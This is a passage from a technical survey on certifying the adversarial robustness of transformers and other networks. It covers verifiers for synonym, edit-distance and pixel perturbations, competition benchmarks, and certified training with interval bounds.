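A verifier that ends with a linear lower bound on the margin can avoid the enclosing shape in its last step. If $w_i$ holds the coefficients for the word at position $i$, $b$ is the constant, and $L_i$ is the list of allowed vectors, including the original $x_i^0$, then

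$$m \;\ge\; b + \sum_i w_i \cdot x_i^0 + \sum_i \min_{s \in L_i} w_i \cdot (s - x_i^0).$$

The verifier finds each minimum by trying only the words on one list, so the work grows with the total length of the lists instead of the number of combinations. If the attacker can change at most $\delta$ words, the verifier keeps the $\delta$ most negative terms of the last sum and drops the rest. The bound may still be loose, because the linear function came from relaxing attention and the other operations.

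Sets of this kind can be large. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) includes a toy task in which an LSTM must decide whether the first and last words of a sequence match, while an attacker can replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After training with interval bounds, the network reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences of 3 to 10 words. The certificate is possible because the right answer doesn't depend on the middle words, however far apart their embeddings are.

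*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports the first certificates for transformers against synonym attacks on long sequences in which any word can change to any of its synonyms. DeepT had a high success rate on sequences for which checking every combination of synonyms would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as running DeepT. If one DeepT run takes as long as classifying 1,000 sentences, those sequences had roughly 100,000 to a million combinations, about as many as 17 to 20 words with one synonym each would produce, so checking them all would have been slow but possible.

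### When trying every sentence is the better proof

A synonym list defines a finite set of sentences, so running the classifier on all of them is also a proof. If a sentence has $n$ words with $k$ synonyms each, and at most $\delta$ of them can change, the number of sentences to try is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{\delta} \binom{n}{j} k^j.$$

For 20 words with five synonyms each, and a small classifier that handles 10,000 sentences per second, this gives:

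| Words that can change | Sentences to try | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.01 seconds |
| 2 | 4,851 | 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | 147,351 | 15 seconds |
| 6 | 657 million | 18 hours |
| 20 | $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ | 11,600 years |

For up to three changes, enumeration is the better method. It always determines whether the classifier is robust, and when the classifier fails, it finds a sentence it misclassifies. Because it runs the actual program, it also accounts for floating-point rounding, as long as the deployed system computes in the same way. When Xu and colleagues allowed one synonym replacement, their best linear bounds verified 65.0% of SST-2 sentences. About a hundred runs of the classifier per sentence would have given the exact percentage that are robust.

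Bound propagation is useful when many words can change at once, because its running time depends much less on the number of combinations than enumeration's does. Larger models also make enumeration less practical by slowing each run, but their bounds take longer to compute too, and get looser with depth.

### Insertions, deletions and swaps

Typing errors and rewording often change the number of words, which neither a ball nor a synonym list allows. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) introduced ARC, a verifier for such changes. The user writes a rule for each change, giving where it applies and what it puts there, and limits how often it can occur. For example, the rules might allow one deletion of either "to" or "the" and one replacement of "movie" with "film" or "movies". The phrase "to the movie" then has nine versions,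 including "the film" and "to movies".

ARC doesn't have to run the LSTM on every version of a sentence because different versions share their beginnings. It groups the LSTM's possible hidden states according to the number of words read, the number of original words used up, and the changes already made, then encloses each group in an interval. An LSTM's next state depends only on its current state and the next word, so ARC can compute each group from earlier groups. The number of groups grows far more slowly than the number of versions. According to the abstract, ARC can certify sets too large to enumerate, and training with it gives high certified accuracy.

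In *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024), Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni extended ARC to transformers in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. They had to solve two problems to build this extension, which they call ARC-Tran.

Transformers add a vector for each word's position to its embedding. If an attacker deletes "to" from "to the", the word "the" moves from position 2 to position 1 and gets a different position vector. Deleting the first word of a 20-word sentence changes the inputs for all 19 remaining words. ARC-Tran therefore stores word vectors and position vectors separately and combines them only after it has determined each word's final position.

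The other problem is that attention uses all earlier words, while ARC tracks only the latest state. Suppose the text is "A B", the only synonym of "A" is "a", the only synonym of "B" is "b", and the attacker can make one replacement. The attacker can produce "a B" or "A b". If the verifier stores the keys of both words and encloses these two cases in a box, the box also contains the keys for "a b". That text requires two replacements, so the box does not preserve the limit on the number of changes.

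ARC-Tran avoids this by computing attention one word at a time. If $s_i$ is the attention score between the last position and word $i$, and $v_i$ is that word's value, then the output follows from

$$g_i = \log\big(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}\big), \qquad f_i = \sigma(s_i - g_{i-1})\,v_i + \sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i)\,f_{i-1},$$

starting from $g_1 = s_1$ and $f_1 = v_1$. Here $g_i$ is the logarithm of the softmax denominator so far, and $f_i$ is the weighted average of the first $i$ values. The two sigmoids always sum to one, so each step mixes the new value with the previous average. The final $f_n$ is exactly the usual attention output, but each step needs only the previous pair $(g, f)$, as in a recurrent network. The scores still depend on the last word's query, so the verifier needs that query, or bounds on it, from the first step.

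Interval bounds ignore the constraint that the sigmoids sum to one. To recover some of it, ARC-Tran rewrites the second formula in two ways, each with only one sigmoid, for example $f_i = f_{i-1} + \sigma(s_i - g_{i-1})(v_i - f_{i-1})$, and keeps the overlap of the two resulting intervals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that zonotopes would preserve the constraint better.

They tested a one-layer transformer with two heads and no layer normalisation on SST-2, allowing up to two duplicated words and two synonym replacements. Because they also tried every allowed sentence, the results show the verifier's looseness exactly, without relying on an attack that might miss something:

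| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified by ARC-Tran | Robust by enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 9.1% | 63.3% |
| With randomly altered sentences | 80.5% | 9.0% | 67.3% |
| With HotFlip, a gradient-based attack | 79.8% | 14.2% | 71.2% |
| With ARC-Tran's bounds | 79.2% | 64.8% | 72.7% |

The verifier certifies only about one in seven of the ordinary model's robust cases. Training with the verifier's own bounds closes most of the gap between certified and robust cases, but mainly by making the network easier to verify. Compared with HotFlip training, it raises the certified share by 51 percentage points but the share that is actually robust by only 1.5. Enumeration gives the stronger result in every row.

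Zhang and colleagues note that the transformer has higher certified and exhaustive accuracy than the LSTM in their 2021 work, despite lower ordinary accuracy. They suggest that the transformer may be more robust or easier to verify. Exhaustive accuracy doesn't depend on a verifier, so at least part of the difference must come from greater robustness.

The rules can also describe deletions and swaps, but these experiments did not test them. The method is limited to one layer because, in a second layer, each word's key and value already depend on all the words before it, so the simple recursion no longer covers the whole network. Computing attention one word at a time is also slower on graphics processors than the usual matrix multiplication.

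Other researchers define the allowed changes differently. According to Casadio and colleagues, Welbl and colleagues (2020) used interval bounds to check that a model does not become more confident when an attacker deletes any subset of the words. This property suits deletion better than requiring an unchanged prediction, because deleting enough words can remove the evidence for any answer.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) measures the distance between two texts as the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. A text of 100 characters, using only letters and spaces, has about 5,300 neighbours at distance one and around 14 million at distance two. Checking every neighbour is therefore easy for one edit and slow but feasible for two. The 2026 transformer verifiers of Liu and colleagues and Huang and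 colleagues still certify balls around word embeddings, so their larger radii don't by themselves extend the guarantee to more kinds of text change.

### Ranking words by certified radius

Shi and colleagues offer another use for the balls, which works even if they don't contain any other words. If the prediction depends heavily on a word, a small change to that word's vector should change the prediction, so the word's certified radius should be small. Comparing radii within a sentence could then show which words matter most.

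They tested this on 100 SST sentences with a one-layer transformer, dividing each word's radius by the length of its embedding. People had rated each word's sentiment from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive), and Shi and colleagues took the distance from the neutral rating of 2 as its importance. They compared certified radii with attack bounds and with gradients, which measure the effect of a very small movement. The average importance scores were:

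| Method | Word ranked most important | Word ranked least important |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Attack bound | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Certified radius | 0.57 | 0.01 |

A good ranking scores high in the first column and low in the second, and ranking by certified radius does best in both. In ten Yelp reviews, the words it ranked as most important were mostly ones such as "terrible", "great" and "best", and the least important were mostly full stops. The top words ranked by gradient also included "food" twice and "service" once. Shi and colleagues argue that certified radii do better because they account for larger movements.

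The advantage is clearest for unimportant words, and dividing by embedding length may explain part of this. If full stops have short embeddings, the division makes their radii look large even if the model is no less sensitive to them. Ranking words by embedding length alone would test this. The human ratings also describe words by themselves, so they don't directly measure how much a word affects this model's prediction for a particular sentence. For example, "not" can reverse the meaning of a review without expressing much sentiment of its own.

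The ranking may also work less well in deeper networks, where the radius depends more on the looseness of the bounds. On SST, the smallest certified radius in a sentence was on average 8% below the sentence's mean radius for the one-layer model, but only 2% below it for the three-layer model. The attack bounds varied by about 15% in both cases, so the deeper model still seems more sensitive to some words than to others. On Yelp, however, the difference in certified radii grew from 20% to 42%.

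## What has been certified for small vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Certificates for these models cover small pixel changes, which avoids most of the problems with balls around word embeddings.

### Pixels compared with word embeddings

CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, stores each image as 3,072 colour values. Each value has 256 possible levels, which most programs rescale to between 0 and 1. If every value can move by up to one level, or 1/255, the perturbation set contains about $10^{1466}$ images that can be stored in this format. They all look the same to a person, so they should all get the same label. Every other point in the set differs from one of these images by at most half a level in each value. By contrast, almost all points in a ball around a word's embedding match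 no word.

There are too many possible images to test each one, unlike the sentences that can be made from a short synonym list. Pixels have a fixed scale, so a developer cannot enlarge a certified radius by rescaling the embeddings.

The step from pixels to tokens loses no precision. Cutting an image into patches and multiplying each by a matrix is the same as a convolution, which is linear (*STR-Cert*, Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024), and the position vectors added to the patches are constants.

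Images are harder to verify than text in one respect, because changing all the pixels makes every token uncertain. For an image with 16 patches, all 256 attention scores per head in the first layer involve products of two uncertain numbers, whereas only one score does when a single word changes. CROWN-BaF also loses the saving it gets when few tokens change. A linear bound in terms of the input needs 3,072 coefficients for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 256 for one word with a 256-dimensional embedding.

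Pixel boxes also leave out many harmless changes. Rotating an image slightly can change some pixels a lot, so a box that contains all the rotated versions is very wide. Shao and colleagues could not certify any image against rotation in a reasonable time, and they estimate that splitting the range of angles finely enough could take weeks per image.

### GenBaB and how it splits attention

In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended branch-and-bound from ReLU networks to networks with products, exponentials and other nonlinear operations. Their method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines α-CROWN's adjustable slopes with splitting. It works as follows:

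1. Compute a lower bound on the margin with adjustable slopes, and stop if it is positive.
2. Otherwise, choose a neuron that feeds a nonlinear operation and split its range $[l, u]$ at a point $p$. This gives two cases, $[l, p]$ and $[p, u]$.
3. Bound the margin in each case, discard the cases with positive bounds, and keep the others for further splitting.
4. Stop when no cases remain, which completes the proof, or when time runs out.

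GenBaB splits neurons rather than operations because one neuron can feed several operations. For example, an entry of a key is multiplied by a query entry at every position, so one split tightens the bounds on all those products.

The bound for each case only has to hold for inputs that put the neuron in that case's half of the range. For the case $h \le p$, the verifier adds $\beta(h - p)$ to its lower bound, where $\beta \ge 0$. This term is never positive in that case, so the bound remains valid. A gradient method chooses the $\beta$ that raises the final bound the most.

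**Where to split.** A ReLU has an obvious split point at 0, because it is linear on both sides. An exponential or a product is still curved after any split, so GenBaB chooses the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines. For $e^s$ on $[-2, 2]$, with a chord above and the tangent at the midpoint below, the area is 11.0 without a split, 3.35 after a split at 0, and 2.56 after a split near 0.6, which gives the steeper part of the curve the shorter range. For a single product, the middle is always best. GenBaB computes these points in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores them in a table that works for every image. This took about 12 minutes for a vision transformer.

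GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would help, because computing the full bound for every candidate would take too long. For each candidate, it updates only the relaxations of the operations directly after the neuron, which gives a new linear bound on the margin in terms of that neuron. It then replaces the neuron with its stored linear bounds in terms of the pixels, which avoids propagating bounds through the layers in between, and uses the result as the basis for its estimate.

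### What splitting achieved on CIFAR-10

Shi, Jin and colleagues trained four vision transformers with one or two layers and three or six attention heads. They used adversarial training because tiny perturbations usually fool normally trained networks, in which case there is no robustness to prove. In the tests, every pixel value could change by up to 1/255.

They removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify. They also removed those for which projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient towards a wrong answer, found an adversarial example. They kept at most 100 of the remaining images per model and gave GenBaB 300 seconds for each:

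| Model | Images left | DeepT | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

GenBaB verified 242 of the 300 images, compared with 22 for the same verifier without splitting. The 58 images GenBaB did not verify may include some for which the model is not robust but the attack failed.

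Almost all of the improvement comes from splitting ReLUs, which alone verified 235 images. Also splitting attention and the other nonlinear operations added only seven. One reason may be that a ReLU becomes exact after a single split, whereas halving the range of one query entry only halves the mean gap of one product in each score that uses it. In a head of width 16 with equal ranges, that removes about 3% of the score's mean gap, and halving the ranges of all 16 query entries would create $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ cases. The feed-forward ReLUs may also be the main source of looseness in these shallow models.

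The filter had already removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, so DeepT's two successes show that it adds very little to CROWN on these models, not that it can certify almost no images. Any large advantage over linear bounds must appear elsewhere, perhaps in deeper networks or for other perturbation sets.

### The vision-transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP

Research groups have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest edition, held in July 2026, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout earns none.

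The α,β-CROWN team proposed the vision-transformer benchmark, which uses two CIFAR-10 models:

| | PGD_2_3_16 | IBP_3_3_8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Training perturbation | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Clean accuracy | 59.8% | 62.2% |

Both models were trained mainly on adversarial examples, and the second was also trained with a small penalty based on interval bounds. The models use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed statistics and is therefore linear. As in the GenBaB experiments, every pixel value can change by up to 1/255.

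Image selection was also similar. The team removed images that plain CROWN could verify and images that a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts could break. For each model, they then picked 100 of the remaining images at random and set a limit of 100 seconds per image. These limits add up to 5.6 hours across the models, just under the competition's limit of six hours per benchmark.

A tool's score on this benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how often the models are robust, because the benchmark excludes images that any basic linear verifier can certify and images that a strong attack can break. This filter also leaves almost no images with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that declared every image robust would score very well and rarely be penalized for wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers and refer readers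 to a separate soundness test that includes vision transformers.

α,β-CROWN came first in the 2026 competition overall, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. This ranking adds up scores from all benchmarks, and the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points however few instances it solves. It therefore does not show how many vision-transformer images any tool verified. GenBaB's 65 out of 72 for two layers and three heads is a rough guide, but its time limit was three times as long and its model had a different training perturbation.

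The 2026 edition also tightened the rules on rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the input limits. If its outputs meet the conditions only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof.

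Another benchmark in the competition includes vision transformers but varies far fewer inputs. It connects an image generator to a network that estimates a distance from the generated image. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. Only that distance and four noise variables vary, so a verifier could split the input ranges directly, which would be impractical with 3,072 pixel values.

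### Vertex-CROWN on digits and clothing

Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested Vertex-CROWN, their verifier built on the exact softmax solution, on models with a single attention layer. Their simplest classifiers apply a linear map directly after attention. Each image of a handwritten digit has 16 patches, and the table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each verifier certified:

| Task | $\epsilon$ | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
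|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| Zeros and ones | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| Zeros and ones | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| Ten digits | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| Ten digits | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The results are averages over three training runs, each tested on up to 1,000 images for the task with only zeros and ones and up to 500 for the task with all ten digits. Clean accuracy was 99.2% on zeros and ones and 87.5% on ten digits. Counting misclassified images as failures lowers the certified rates at $\epsilon = 0.03$ slightly, to about 77% for zeros and ones and 1% for ten digits.

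The better softmax bound helps in both tasks, but it still certifies almost nothing for the ten-digit model at 0.03. With ten classes, the verifier must prove that nine margins are positive instead of one. The ten-digit model may also be less robust. Without attack results for these images, it is unclear how many more of them a perfect verifier could certify.

The more realistic models have a full block, with attention, a residual connection and a feed-forward part. The verifier for these models is the hybrid that keeps the higher of CROWN's and Vertex-CROWN's bounds, separately for each rival class. The data were Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images. The certified percentages were:

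| Data and block | Clean accuracy | $\epsilon$ | CROWN | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, width 32, 4 heads | 70.8 | 0.01 | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| Clothing, width 32, 4 heads | 70.8 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| Clothing, width 32, 4 heads | 70.8 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Clothing, width 16, 2 heads | 67.2 | 0.02 | 9.6 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, width 32, 4 heads | 34.6 | 0.005 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, width 32, 4 heads | 34.6 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

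These rates cover the first 100 test images in each of five training runs, and misclassified images count as uncertified. The 14.0% for clothing is therefore 70 of 500 images, or about 20% of the 358 the models classified correctly.

For the larger clothing model, the hybrid's advantage depends strongly on $\epsilon$. At 0.01, it improved the lower bound on only 31% of the correctly classified images, probably because the score ranges are narrow enough for CROWN's linear softmax bounds to fit well. At 0.02, it improved the bound on 99.7% of them, but it certified the same number of images as Vertex-CROWN alone, so including CROWN's own bound added none.

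The narrower clothing model has nearly twice as many certificates at 0.02 as the wider one, but its clean accuracy is 3.6 percentage points lower. It has fewer products to relax, which could explain the extra certificates, but it may also be more robust.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi report that, for a full block trained on digits, CROWN took 0.11 seconds per image and the hybrid took 1.13 seconds. Solving the softmax problem took only about 0.0002 seconds of the hybrid's time. Most of the rest went to bounding the scores, the values and the layers after attention.

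### Vertex-CROWN against ten minutes of splitting

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also compared Vertex-CROWN with the branch-and-bound version of α,β-CROWN, which had up to 600 seconds per problem. They used small synthetic attention blocks with four tokens, not trained image classifiers, and 24 problems per setting:

| Setting | α-CROWN | Branch-and-bound | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 16, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 12 certified, 1.5 s | 12 certified, 268 s | 15 certified, 0.03 s |
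| Width 32, $\epsilon = 0.03$ | 6 certified, 1.8 s | 7 certified, 395 s | 12 certified, 0.04 s |

The times are averages per problem. Vertex-CROWN was about 10,000 times faster and certified more problems, although the numbers are small. Two branch-and-bound runs in each setting ended in an error and counted as uncertified.

Splitting gained at most one certificate over α-CROWN here, compared with 220 on the CIFAR-10 models. This is probably because these blocks have few or no ReLUs to split, and the GenBaB results suggest that splitting products and exponentials helps little. If so, branch-and-bound would do better on a model with a feed-forward part, where Vertex-CROWN has no special advantage. In principle, a verifier could also combine the two methods by using the exact softmax solution to bound the margin in each case that splitting creates.

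### Reading words in photographs

Shao and colleagues certified a larger and deeper model than those in the other image experiments. Their verifier, STR-Cert, is for scene text recognition models, which read a word from a photograph of, say, a street sign. The model they certified has five transformer layers and about 700,000 parameters. It splits a greyscale image of 20 by 100 pixels into 80 patches and predicts a sequence of characters.

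A certificate must show that none of the characters can change. The model chooses each one from 42 symbols, including a marker for the end of the word. For a five-letter word and its end marker, the verifier must prove that 246 margins are positive, 41 for each of the six symbols.

STR-Cert works backwards through the network, as CROWN does, and uses the LSE softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues. The model's normalisation only subtracts the mean, which is a linear operation. STR-Cert uses the fact that attention weights sum to one by replacing the weight that has the widest range with one minus the sum of the others.

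This replacement is sound and needs no further relaxation, but it discards the replaced weight's own range. In the earlier example with values 0, 1 and 2, the weight ranges alone give a lower bound of 0.190 on the output. Replacing the weight on the value 1 raises the bound to 0.276, but replacing the weight on the value 2 lowers it to $-0.361$. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the replacement never reduced the certified percentage. A verifier could avoid loosening the bound by computing it with and without the replacement and keeping the higher result.

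They tested six datasets of word images and tried to certify the first 200 correctly read images in each. These are the average percentages certified over the six datasets for models of three depths:

| Layers | $\epsilon = 0.001$ | $\epsilon = 0.003$ | $\epsilon = 0.005$ | $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97 | 72 | 56 | 27 |
| 5 | 97 | 71 | 55 | 26 |
| 6 | 93 | 61 | 43 | 18 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the two smallest perturbations are smaller than one intensity step in an ordinary 8-bit image. With five layers and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the rate also varies widely by dataset, from 11.5% on blurred pictures taken with a wearable camera to 41.5% on digitally created images.

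Shao and colleagues attribute the lower rates of the deeper models to errors that compound from layer to layer. At 0.003, the rate drops by about ten percentage points from five layers to six but by only one from four to five, so differences between the trained models probably matter as well.

The comparison with recurrent models is more informative because it tests the expectation that longer sequences hurt them more than the transformer. Shao and colleagues also certified two text recognisers with LSTMs, which read out the word step by step. For words of more than nine characters, the certified percentage falls sharply for both LSTM recognisers. It falls less for the transformer because it predicts all characters in parallel. Certifying the transformer took 14 seconds per image on average, compared with 49 and 92 seconds for the LSTM recognisers.

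The transformer's overall advantage appears only at larger perturbations. At $\epsilon = 0.003$, the better LSTM model has an average certified rate of 73%, slightly above the transformer's 71%. At $\epsilon = 0.005$, the LSTM's rate is 40%, below the transformer's 55%.

### Which results are comparable

The table below brings together results from all three groups. A dash means that there is no figure to compare:

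| Model and verifier | Data | $\epsilon$ | Clean accuracy | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 6 heads, GenBaB | CIFAR-10 | 0.0039 | – | 78% of filtered images | up to 300 s |
| 2 layers, 6 heads, GenBaB | CIFAR-10 | 0.0039 | – | 81% of filtered images | up to 300 s |
| 5 layers, STR-Cert | Words | 0.005 | – | 55% of correct images | 14 s |
| Attention only, Vertex-CROWN | Zeros and ones | 0.03 | 99.2% | 77.8% of correct images | – |
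| Attention only, Vertex-CROWN | Ten digits | 0.02 | 87.5% | 12.9% of correct images | – |
| Full block, hybrid | Ten digits | 0.02 | 74.9% | 14.3% of correct images | 1.1 s |
| Full block, hybrid | Clothing | 0.02 | 70.8% | 14.0% of all images | – |
| Full block, hybrid | CIFAR-10 in grey | 0.01 | 34.6% | 2.6% of all images | – |

The two GenBaB percentages cover only difficult images, so they are not certified accuracies. They are useful for comparing verifiers on the same model, but not for comparing models, because each model has its own filtered set of images.

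The two ten-digit rows use the same data, $\epsilon$ and counting method. The full block has a slightly higher certified rate despite its extra nonlinear stage, which suggests that differences between trained models can outweigh the looseness one more stage adds. But its clean accuracy is much lower, so the two models have similar numbers of certificates per hundred test images (11.3 for the attention-only model and 10.7 for the full block).

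As a share of all images, the rate for the full blocks is about 10.7% for digits and 14.0% for clothing. The unadjusted rates seem nearly equal because they use different denominators.

Neither group reports results for both GenBaB and Vertex-CROWN on the same trained image classifier, so the table does not show which is the better verifier for images. Vertex-CROWN's perturbations on digit and clothing images are five to eight times as large as GenBaB's on colour photographs, but the digit and clothing images are much simpler.

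## Training transformers so that they can be certified

Most of the results so far are for networks that were already trained, whereas certified training uses a verifier during training. It computes the loss from the worst-case margin that the verifier can prove, so gradient descent moves towards weights for which the proof succeeds. One example is training with ARC-Tran's bounds.

### The loss and its schedule

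Let $m_j(x)$ be the margin over rival class $j$, and let $m_j^L$ be the lower bound that a verifier proves for it over the perturbation set. The usual training loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, equals $\log(1 + \sum_j e^{-m_j})$. It falls whenever a margin rises, so putting the lower bounds in place of the margins gives an upper limit on the loss at the worst input in the set. Certified training minimises a mixture of the two:

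$$L = (1 - \kappa)\,\log\Big(1 + \sum_j e^{-m_j(x)}\Big) + \kappa\,\log\Big(1 + \sum_j e^{-m_j^L}\Big).$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the margin on an example is 2 with a lower bound of $-3$. The loss is 0.13 on the margin and 3.05 on the bound. If training lowers the margin to 1.5 but raises the bound to 1.2, the losses become 0.20 and 0.26. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the total loss falls from 1.59 to 0.23. The margin is smaller, but the example is now certified because the bound is positive.

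The lower bound can rise in three ways, because

$$m^L = m(x) - \underbrace{\big(m(x) - \min m\big)}_{\text{real sensitivity}} - \underbrace{\big(\min m - m^L\big)}_{\text{looseness}}.$$

Adversarial training computes the loss at inputs that an attack finds, so it mainly reduces real sensitivity. Certified training also reduces looseness.

At the start of training, the bounds are usually so loose that the worst-case loss gives little guidance. Researchers therefore enlarge the perturbation set gradually. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues enclose the embeddings of a word's allowed replacements in a box and shrink the box towards the original word by a factor $\epsilon$, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 while $\kappa$ rises from 0 to its final value. Training then continues with the full box. Using the full box from the start lowered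 a convolutional network's certified accuracy by 5 percentage points. Keeping $\kappa$ fixed did no harm, so the growing box seems to be the part of the schedule that matters.

### Why loose intervals can train better than tight bounds

Interval bounds certify almost nothing on transformers trained in the ordinary way, but *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes them as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) compares five relaxations on four datasets, using fully connected and convolutional networks, and finds that no tight relaxation consistently outperforms intervals.

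Transformers can be trained so that they can be certified partly because the looseness of the bounds depends on the weights. If a network computes $w_1 x - w_2 x$ along two separate paths, the interval for the result has half-width $(|w_1| + |w_2|)\epsilon$, although the true half-width is $|w_1 - w_2|\epsilon$. A network that puts the whole weight $w_1 - w_2$ on one path computes the same function, and its interval is exact. Gradient descent can move from the first network to the second, whereas a verifier cannot change the weights.

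The 2021 paper attributes the rest of the paradox to two properties of the loss, continuity and sensitivity. A tight bound can be discontinuous. For example, let $-2 \le x \le 2$ and let the margin be $\max(0, x + b) - x$, where $b$ is a weight adjusted in training. For $b$ near 0, the true minimum is $b$. The usual rule for linear bounds gives the ReLU a lower line of slope 1 if $b \ge 0$ and slope 0 if $b < 0$. The lower bound on the margin is therefore $b$ in the first case and $-2$ in the second, so it jumps by 2 as $b$ crosses zero. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. The interval bound is $-2$ in both cases, which is looser but continuous.

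Sensitivity is how much the loss changes when the weights change slightly. In a linear bound, the slopes depend on the ranges of earlier neurons, so each early weight affects the final bound through many paths, some of which involve a division. Interval bounds are simpler functions of the weights.

Xu and colleagues start training with their mixture of interval and backward linear bounds, then shift the weight to pure interval bounds as the perturbation grows. On CIFAR-10, where each pixel can change by up to 8/255, this raised a convolutional network's certified accuracy to 33.4%, from 30.4% with interval training throughout. Tight bounds can thus be useful early in training even if intervals are the better objective later.

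### How attention can destabilise the first epochs

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) identifies exploding bounds as an obstacle to interval training. It addresses them with a different initialisation, a regularisation term during warm-up, and batch normalisation throughout, which together let convolutional networks train on much shorter schedules. The paper does not cover attention, but a rough calculation suggests that attention makes the problem worse.

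Suppose a layer has width 64, four heads and 32 tokens, with random weights of typical size 1/8 and inputs of typical size 1. If every input can move by 0.1, the intervals have a half-width of about 0.64 for each query or key entry and about 5.7 for each score. When all the scores have the same centre, the interval for each attention weight runs from almost 0 to almost 1. Interval bounds don't enforce the constraint that the weights sum to one, so the upper limits of the 32 weights add up to nearly 32, and the bounds on the weighted sum of values become correspondingly wide.

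The gradient also becomes less useful, because each upper limit is so close to 1 that its derivative with respect to the score limits is about 0.0003, compared with a maximum of 0.25. The loss is large, but its gradient does little to narrow the scores. Shrinking the values reduces the loss more easily, and a network that does this too early may stop using attention. If the inputs move by only 0.01, the score half-width is 0.43 and the upper limits add up to about 2.3, so gradients can still pass through softmax. A gradual schedule keeps training in this range until the weights have adapted. Varying the schedule with and without attention would test this explanation.

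### Certified training for text in 2019

Two groups introduced certified training for text classifiers in 2019, before any transformer verifier existed. Jia and colleagues allowed every word to change to a similar word. They used IMDB, a set of long film reviews, and SNLI, where a classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A typical IMDB review had about $10^{31}$ allowed versions. Each cell below gives certified accuracy, with accuracy under a search-based attack in brackets:

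| Model and data | Ordinary training | Random substitutions | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 0.1 (7.9) | 0.3 (35.2) | 74.2 (75.0) |
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.0 (6.9) | 0.0 (33.0) | 63.0 (64.7) |
| Word sums, SNLI | 2.3 (40.5) | 7.7 (68.5) | 72.7 (75.0) |
| With attention, SNLI | 1.4 (40.3) | 1.4 (70.8) | 72.4 (73.7) |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two numbers in each cell. After certified training, these numbers differ by at most 2.3 points, so interval bounds are nearly exact for these networks. The model in the last row uses attention between the words of the two sentences, though it is not a transformer. Interval training can therefore work through dot products and softmax in a shallow network.

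Jia and colleagues also pass each pretrained word vector through a learned linear map and a ReLU before they draw the box. This lets training rearrange the synonyms so that a box fits them closely. When they left out this step or drew the box before it, the convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

The other group was Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. (They are not the group that developed the adjustable product planes in 2026.) They lowered the weight on the ordinary loss from 1 to 0.25 during training, and checked the results by trying every allowed version of each text. For film-review sentences from SST with up to three typing errors, the accuracies of their convolutional networks were:

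| Training | Unchanged text | Under the HotFlip attack | Over every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random typing errors | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial, with HotFlip | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Certified, with intervals | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

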